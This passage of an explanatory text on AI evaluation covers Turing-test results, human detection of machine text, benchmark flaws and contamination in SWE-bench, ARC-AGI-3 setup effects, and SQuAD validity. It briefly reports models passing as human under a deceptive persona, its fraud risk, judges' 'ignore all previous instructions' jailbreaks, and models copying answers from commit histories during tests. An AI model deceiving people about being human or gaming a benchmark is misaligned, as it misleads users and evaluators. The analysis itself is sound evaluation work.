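GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is stronger evidence than a draw would have been. A win rate near 50% can mean that judges cannot tell the machine from a person, or that the researchers ran too few games to show that judges can. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games (42%) among Prolific users. With so few games, the shortfall from 50% was not statistically significant, so by the usual rule it passed with that group, although it clearly failed with the undergraduates.

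*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a machine passed the Turing test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. Across 36 games, 47% of the judges' final verdicts were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. The true share of right verdicts could be between about 32% and 63%, so the judges may still have had a moderate ability to spot the machine.

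The San Diego results also show how weak the 2014 threshold was. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games with Prolific users. Two more wins would have put it over the threshold that Eugene Goostman became famous for passing.

Five minutes is a short time, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with fifteen-minute chats. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. The difference between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59% could be due to the model, the extra time or both. Llama provides a cleaner comparison because it had the same persona and its judges came from Prolific both times. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

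### What the judges went by

Turing had imagined an oral examination in chess, arithmetic and verse. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 27% concerned style, such as a typing error or a "human" choice of words. This was the most common kind. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed, for example whether the witness avoided questions. Some judges said only that they could just tell.

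Judges were right most often when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love.

One of the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict was that a witness lacked knowledge "that any AI should know". Appearing ignorant therefore helps a modern language model pass as human, as Turing had foreseen with arithmetic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

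Many judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, so gullibility does not explain all of its wins. One remarked that an AI would not be so rude. By 2025 people were used to chatbots that were helpful and polite, so a program too simple to be helpful or polite could seem human by contrast.

### One model, two win rates

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the minimal prompt and 73% with the persona, a difference of 37 points, give or take about 10. The model had the same knowledge and ability to reason in both conditions. The persona, a paragraph about slang and shyness, cannot have doubled what the model understood, so the win rate does not measure its level of understanding.

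The same mistake can make a system look worse than it is. GPT-4o could write working programs and explain a legal contract, but it scored 21%, about the same as ELIZA. Ranking understanding by these scores would imply that sixty years of research had brought no progress. In an earlier test with one witness at a time, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it had a persona to play.

Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model so that it needed no prompt. They also deny that the persona was only a trick, because the machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than an actual person, and superficial touches alone would not achieve that.

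The result is genuine, but it depended on giving GPT-4.5 a particular set of instructions, just as Astra's 99.9% depended on particular software. GPT-4.5 did worse with the minimal prompt, which told it exactly what it had to achieve but left it to work out how to behave, and it failed to do so. Bergen interprets this to mean that these models can appear human but are not as good at figuring out what that would take.

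A win rate of 73% means that judges picked the model as the human more often than they picked the real person. This can happen because judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI, and a model may fit their idea of a person better than a real student who types formally. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Expectations also change, so the same model with the same prompt could score differently in a few years, once people associate its slang with chatbots.

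### Impersonation as a capacity in its own right

Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test measures substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. More narrowly, it measures whether a model can make people falsely believe it is human. Jones describes the test as "a game about lying" for the models. Their case for the test does not depend on whether it measures intelligence.

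This is a risk-relevant capacity, meaning it changes how much harm a system could do or help others do. Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. A fraudster with a convincing chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, instead of the few possible when each one needs a human accomplice. Warwick made a similar argument in 2014, when he called Eugene Goostman's result a wake-up call about cybercrime. The risk of cybercrime was a better reason to take notice than the claim about thinking machines, although Eugene Goostman was a weak example of it.

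The persona prompt is no objection for this purpose, because a criminal would write one too. The relevant score is therefore the one with the persona, and the 36% scored without it would dangerously underestimate the risk. Judges' age, education, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict their accuracy, which makes it harder to assume that experienced users are safe.

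The test conditions differ from those of a real fraud in ways that could make a machine either easier or harder to detect. The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and spent the whole chat looking for it. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger has no such warning and no real person alongside for comparison, so the games probably understate how often a machine would go unnoticed. But the judges had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone whose money was at risk. The win rate also provides no evidence of whether a model could carry out the rest of a fraud, in which it must persuade the victim to hand over money or information, perhaps over several weeks, and may have to pass for a particular relative or colleague.

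The result is also limited to text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) applied the Turing test to spoken dialogue and found that people classified 73% of the dialogues correctly. Machine-written text could evidently pass as human more easily than machine speech at that stage, although voice systems are improving.

### When the evidence is there but people miss it

Judges can fail to spot a machine either because its words contain no clues or because the judges miss them. Two studies from October 2026 help tell these possibilities apart.

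*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) compared 37 AI agents with 636 people on six tasks. The language tasks were describing a picture, giving a word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The vision tasks were naming a picture's main colour, listing objects in it, and producing the eye movements of someone looking at it. The researchers ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

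The study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, averages the share of human answers that judges recognized as human and the share of machine answers they recognized as machine-made. Guessing would give an average of 50%. In the conversation task, people recognized 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine's, for an average of about 57%. The averages for the other five tasks were between 53% and 58%.

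Simple AI judges often did better than people. One of them, a standard statistical classifier, recognized 72% of human picture captions and 83% of machine captions without seeing the pictures, while people recognized 67% and 46%. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, was the hardest conversational system for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. The comparison was uneven because the classifiers had trained on many labelled examples. When the researchers limited the classifiers' training to the few examples that people had received, people did better on captions, but the classifier still did better on word associations.

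The AI agents did far worse when a judge could ask questions. In a live three-party version, judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time, partly because its replies sometimes included a statement that it was an AI. Their accuracy fell below 100% against a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled.

Zhang and colleagues also found that success at imitation had little to do with conventional performance scores. In the preprint's comparison of picture captions, a program called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was the better imitator. But when Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine language models imitate one another, with models as the judges, the imitation scores agreed with standard benchmarks. A likely reason is that the judges asked questions about science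 and logic as well as looking for telltale style. An imitation game can therefore track reasoning ability if the judges test reasoning, but most of the people in San Diego did not test it.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, looked directly for the clues judges use. They took written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and paired a person's answer with one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. They kept only correct answers, so that judges could not rely on reasoning errors. Each of 3,824 people then judged a single pair and was asked to pick out either the human answer or the AI answer.

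A statistical model that used twelve features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source in 98% of cases for GPT-4 and about 93% for GPT-5. The clues were only slightly weaker with GPT-5, but people were much worse at using them. Their sensitivity score for picking out the human answer, where 0 means guessing, fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 judged the same kind of pair, it scored about 2.0 out of a possible 2.6 or so.

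This seems to be because judges kept using an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges had rightly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer. They could be recognized by their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors, but most judges paid little attention to these features. Frequent chatbot users did better when the task was to pick out the AI answer.

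Zhao and colleagues show that people's failure to tell two sources apart is weak evidence that the sources are alike. Their results do not show that a machine could have identified GPT-4.5 as an AI in San Diego, because nobody had instructed the models in the story experiment to pass as human, and a persona prompt can easily ask for typing errors and loose punctuation. AI judges are also far from reliable in general. In the spoken test they averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges caught only three AI participants in 98 tests.

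### Longer tests and expert judges

Many critics of five-minute tests with untrained judges would like a harder test. Jones and Bergen propose tests lasting an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass a demanding version by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three human rivals for two hours each.

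The evidence so far suggests that such changes would help judges somewhat. GPT-5 still fooled judges who had three times as long, but judges got better at detecting the unguarded Llama 3 as conversations went on. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the 33 AI experts recognized more of the machine answers than the other judges did, but not more of the human ones. A short period of practice with feedback made no significant difference.

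Whether a harder test is better depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about fraud against the public, the most realistic judges are ordinary people who have not been warned, and experts would make the danger look smaller than it is. Longer chats would improve the test, because some frauds require weeks of contact. Experts are the right judges for a bank or an election authority that wants to know whether trained staff could detect a machine. Kurzweil and Kapor's format allows deep questioning, but its three judges would give an even less precise result than the thirty judges did in 2014.

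Making a machine harder to tell from a person does not solve the main problem with using the game to judge understanding, which is that the game tests whether a machine seems human. An expert might expose a model in one message by asking for a calculation that no person could do in their head, and the model would lose because it was too good at arithmetic. A judge interested in understanding should stop asking who is human and question the system about the subject itself, with follow-up questions it could not have prepared for. Turing also described this approach, writing that the game without the human rival is an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has merely "learnt it parrot fashion".

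## Checking how a benchmark score was produced

Most published claims about AI capability rest on benchmarks, which are more like a written exam than the conversation Turing proposed. A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the questions, the software around the model, how the answers are marked and the number of attempts.

### From 500 tasks to one percentage

By February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was 80.9%. The benchmark is a filtered version of SWE-bench, which Cognition used to test Devin. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug.

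A tester's choice of tasks can change a score. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its staff have validated on their own computers. A model that solved 80.9% of all 500 would score between 80.3% and 83.6% on those 484, depending on how many of the 16 missing tasks it had solved.

You also can't tell from a model's name how it was run, because many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort and 62.7% at "max" with the same standard software. It even scored lower at "low" than at "none".

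The tester's software passes the task to the model, lets it run commands and controls when the attempt ends. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its software in February 2026, so the same model could score differently before and after that date. The computer's setup can also affect the score. In the original SWE-bench, some correct repairs could fail because the tester used a different operating system or version of Python.

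To mark a repair, the software runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set already passes and should still pass after the repair, to check that nothing else broke. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a repair that passes 19 out of 20 tests gets none.

Finally, someone turns the passes and failures into a percentage. In a single run over 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the score has to be a multiple of 0.2%. The published 80.9% is not, so it is either an average over several runs or based on a different number of tasks. A company might also report the best of several runs, or the best of several private variants, as some did on Arena.

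### Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024 because faults in the original benchmark could make models look worse than they were. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems.

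Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

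In 49 of the 82, the tests rejected correct repairs that differed in some detail from the developers' own. One task was to fix a program that draws diagrams of code but was ignoring some of the information in it. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. A model that fixed the problem using a function with any other name would fail before the tests checked what its code did.

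In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults in one change. The task described only one of them, but its tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault correctly but still failed. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and the flawed ones could account for all but about 13 of those failures. Such flaws matter little when the best models solve a third of the tasks, but when the best models solve four-fifths, the flaws can hide most of the remaining difference between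 them.

### Contamination

Faulty items usually lower a score, while contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually raises it. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its tasks come from public projects, and AI companies train models on the code, discussions and release notes of such projects.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a popular tool for building websites. The task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, so it was using knowledge from outside the task.

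To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the description and the developers' repair, and it could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the repair or specific details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when the prompt contained only the task's identification number.

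These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, which goes further than the published evidence, since models may also have been getting better at programming.

Comparing models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar items is one way to estimate how much familiarity raises a score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older programming tests, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap may exist because problems that appear often on the internet are also easier. Newer items, such as the recent software flaws that OpenAI used alongside ExploitBench, give clearer evidence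 if they are no harder than the old ones.

### Was the replacement any sounder?

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks from the company Scale AI. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark as well.

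OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation it retracted.

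The top score of 80.3% is too high to have come from sound tasks alone. It means the model passed about 587 tasks, but the benchmark had only 531 sound tasks by the first count and 482 by the second, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. But only about 30 tasks had that flaw by the first count, so the model must also have met requirements that the description omitted or contradicted, either by guessing well or by knowing the answer.

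The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record changes to the code. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test.

SWE-Bench Pro was therefore less contaminated than its predecessor, but its tasks were no better made. The shares of faulty tasks, about 30% in SWE-Bench Pro and at least 16% in its predecessor, are not directly comparable. The earlier audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it would have missed most tasks that were too easy to pass. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without the verdict on each task. With those verdicts, outsiders could check a sample and recalculate every model's score on the sound tasks. OpenAI has further reason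 to publish the verdicts because its own models compete on these benchmarks.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Open-source developers write tests to check their own changes, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. The new tasks should avoid that problem, though they cost more.

### One model, two setups

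In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores and results for two rivals. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score for Claude Fable 5.2 without describing the setup. That score is too high to be the standard one, so it is presumably the adapted score.

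| Model | Company | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model ranks first with the adapted setup, but Anthropic's leads by 11 points with the standard one, so the choice of software can change which model appears best.

These percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games completed, so human results are easy to misquote. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

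That estimate comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains why the software affects scores so much. In July 2026 the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

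OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model with two changes to the test setup. It kept the model's private reasoning, and when the record became too long, it summarized older material ("compaction") instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize at first defended its setup, The Decoder reported, saying that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Since September it has published both standard and adapted scores, because it believes they measure different things. The standard score compares models that must all select what to write down themselves, and the adapted score measures what a model can do with its maker's memory features.

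The argument for the standard score is that it depends less on the work of the engineers around the model. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. Its tests with Duke University show how such help can mislead. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had built by hand for such tasks, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. But that result is weak evidence against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategies for any game.

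The adapted score can be defended as closer to ordinary use, because OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. The comparison with people is also more even, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapted setup also produced its higher score for less money. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $24,000 on the adapted setup and between $26,000 and $50,000 on the standard one.

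The adapted score is the better guide for someone deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's own products. The standard score is more useful for comparing how models perform without their makers' memory features. However, using the same interface for every model puts a model at a disadvantage if its maker trained it to rely on something the interface removes.

ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the setup for each result. But its *Results* page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each release, such as 100.00% for GPT-6.2, with no label beside it. Anyone who copies a number from that page will be missing the setup, which readers need to interpret the score.

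### The margin of error

Even with sound items and a suitable setup, a score depends partly on which items the test happens to include. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If a model has probability p of solving an item drawn at random, the result for one item has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

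SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a model solves 70% of 200 items. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way, so the model would probably solve between 64% and 76% of all items of that kind. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%, and it gives a perfect score a margin of zero. It also doesn't account for the problems described above. On SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80.9% has a margin of about 3.4 points, which is much smaller than the 16% of tasks with known flaws.

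Models can also give different answers to the same item on different runs, which is why OpenAI ran o3 64 times. ARC Prize uses a single run, no doubt partly because runs are expensive. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, although every GPT-6 Astra run it published in September cost more than that.

#### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model solves 65% of the same 200 items. If the two results came from separate sets of items, the margin on the 5-point difference would be about 9 points, and the test would not show which model was better. But both models faced the same items, so a tester can compare them item by item:

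| | Second model solves it | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model solves it** | 125 | 15 |
| **First model fails** | 5 | 55 |

The models differ on only 20 items, and the first model wins 15 of those. The other 180 items, which both solved or both failed, favour neither. If b is the number of items that only the first model solved and c the number that only the second solved, the standard error of the difference is

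√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(20 − 100/200)/200, or 2.2 points. The margin of error is about 4.3 points, less than half as wide as before, so the difference of 5 points is probably real.

Pairing works because both models answer the same items. If a test happens to include many hard ones, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. The gain is smaller when the models succeed on different items. If the first model alone had solved 45 items and the second alone 35, the difference would still be 5 points, but the margin would be almost 9 points. Readers can't calculate this margin from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason for testers to publish the result for each item.

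#### Related items

The formula for the standard error is also valid only if each item provides separate evidence. If the 200 items are five questions on each of 40 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, where the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test has only 40 independent results, and the margin of error on a score of 70% grows from 6 points to 14.

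Usually the items are only partly related. With m items in each group and a correlation of r between results within a group, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the margin is √3 times as wide, or about 11 points. SWE-bench Verified has this problem because its 500 tasks come from only 12 projects. A model that can handle one project's code will tend to do well on all the tasks from that project, so 3.4 points is too small a margin for a claim about software projects in general.

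### Saturation

As models improve, their scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. That score can be well below 100% if some items are faulty. When the best models bunch together at a low score, the researchers call it stagnation, because a new method may later separate them.

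One study measures a benchmark's saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks of text-based tasks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classifies as high or very high.

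The figure of nearly half depends heavily on the researchers' decision to replace the number of items with its square root when calculating the standard error, which they did to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78% on 500 items. The index is about 0.25, which is low, if all 500 items are counted, but about 0.94, which is very high, if the calculation uses √500, or about 22. When the researchers used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

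Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but that trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the index uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. The smaller error also makes it easier to tell close competitors apart.

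The researchers found no sign that keeping test items private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to disprove the idea, although Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets among the "myths" they have disproved in a presentation of the study. The main purpose of keeping items private is to prevent contamination, and a private test can still saturate because models have become good at the task.

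Saturation is welcome on a sound test, because a group of models that score near 100% have mastered what the test covers. The only loss is that the test can no longer be used to rank them. On a flawed test, the same scores may reflect faulty items or memorized answers. Akhtar and Reuel consider this the worst case, because regulators may believe that a question about capability has been settled when it has not.

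A benchmark can also be saturated on one setup and not on another. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. By November the three models in the table above were within 2.5 points of one another on the adapted setup but 31 points apart on the standard setup.

### An audit list for a published score

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, which would include the results of any review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. Until that is normal practice, a reader can look for the following:

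1. The version of the benchmark, the number of items the tester ran, and the reason for leaving any out.
2. The exact model and its reasoning setting.
3. The test setup, and whether any rival in the comparison had the same one.
4. The rule for success, and what typical people score under that rule.
5. A review of the items by someone who examined passes as well as failures, with the score on the sound items alone.
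6. The date when the items or their answers became public, and a score on items written after the model's training ended.
7. The number of runs, the margin of error with related items taken into account, and item-by-item results for any close comparison.
8. The scores of the other leading models on the same setup, which show whether the benchmark can still separate them.

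## Checking whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score when the benchmark does not measure the ability it is named after. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (15 January 2018) reported that a program from the Chinese company Alibaba had scored 82.44 on a Stanford University reading test, just above the human score of 82.304. A Microsoft program scored 82.650. CNN announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, a claim that Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected two weeks later. The scores were accurate, so the dispute was about construct validity, meaning whether the test measured reading.

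### What the 2018 reading test asked

The test was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer had to be a stretch of text in the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", because the paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity". A program did not have to find the right article, rephrase anything or detect that a paragraph contained no answer. In a sample of 192 questions, only 13.6% required information from more than one sentence.

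SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are word for word the same as a reference answer, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlap:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the program's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the program supplied. Suppose the program answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". Both of the program's words are in the reference, so P is 1. It supplied two of the four words that count, so R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Its exact match is zero, although it has hardly misread the paragraph.

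The human score came from the same kind of online worker. According to Full Fact, these workers had about 24 seconds per question and earned six cents for each answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to every test question, treated the second as the human answer and marked it against the others. The human exact-match score therefore measures how often one hurried worker highlighted exactly the same words as another. Most mismatches were like the monsoon example. In another case, one person gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as Edinburgh and two others gave the parliament building. Programs also had a small advantage because their answers were marked against all the reference answers, and the human answer was marked against one fewer.

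The 2018 headlines were based on exact-match scores. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human F1 score as 91.221, and programs did not overtake people on F1 until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Alibaba's lead on exact match was 0.136 points, or about 14 questions in 10,000. The choice of human baseline mattered far more. *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 on SQuAD of 80.7, measured by a different method, whereas SQuAD's makers had found 90.5. By the lower figure, programs had passed people by the middle of 2017.

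Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that SQuAD's makers measured human performance to check the dataset's quality, not to find out how well people read. A human score of 82 is useful for that purpose because it shows that about one question in six has more than one reasonable answer.

### What a distracting sentence revealed

A program can often answer a SQuAD question by finding the sentence that shares the most words with it and picking out a name, date or phrase of the right type. This is a shortcut, a regularity in the test items that lets a program answer correctly without having the ability being tested. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model from features such as matching words and sentence structure. It scored only 51% on F1 but found the right sentence 79% of the time.

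Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether published programs relied on such shortcuts. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that looked relevant but did not answer the question. One original question asked which division of the television company ABC handles domestic television distribution. They made the sentence in four steps:

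1. Software changed the question's key words, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. It chose a false answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

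In another example, a paragraph stated that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. One program correctly named Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in that game. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered "Jeff Dean".

These are the F1 scores of people and of the sixteen programs on average:

| Paragraph | People | Programs |
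|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| With one distracting sentence, chosen at random | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| With the most damaging of up to five distracting sentences | 79.5 | 36.4 |

The argument depends on the human scores, because if people had done as badly as the programs, the results would have shown only that the added sentences made the paragraphs confusing. People lost only 3.4 points with a random sentence. Much of their larger loss in the last row occurred because the researchers kept the worst result from five groups of people answering versions of the same question, and at least one group was likely to make a mistake.

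Jia and Liang did not test the Alibaba and Microsoft programs, which came later, but the weakness persisted after those programs made headlines. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a much stronger program did better on the distracting sentences mainly because it did better on SQuAD in general, and that it was little more resistant to the distractions themselves.

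An accurate headline in 2018 would have reported that programs could mark the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph about as consistently as hurried workers could. That was still an important advance. The best F1 had risen from 51% to about 85% in a year. Some of the methods that topped the SQuAD ranking later in 2018 trained a large network on ordinary text before teaching it the task, and these methods led to today's language models. The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages. He was right about the test, but it would have been a serious mistake to conclude that machine reading was making no progress.

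### From a name to a measurement

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about wishful names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he complained that researchers call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they need to prove. He recommended calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

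A reader can also replace a benchmark's name with a meaningless label. In 2018, the sentence "Computers beat people at T0034, which involves marking the words in a paragraph that answer a question" would have alarmed nobody. Anyone who wanted to call T0034 "reading" would have had to give reasons.

Branford and Kraft describe the steps such reasons have to cover. People begin with a loose concept, such as mathematical ability, which an engineer and a cognitive scientist may use differently. Researchers choose one definition for a stated purpose, build a test to fit it, and obtain scores. If any step fails, the scores don't properly measure the concept. Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, and they have developed several ways to check their tests. A test has content validity if its items cover the ability as defined. It has convergent validity if its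 scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those from tests of different abilities. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance elsewhere.

### Do the items cover the ability?

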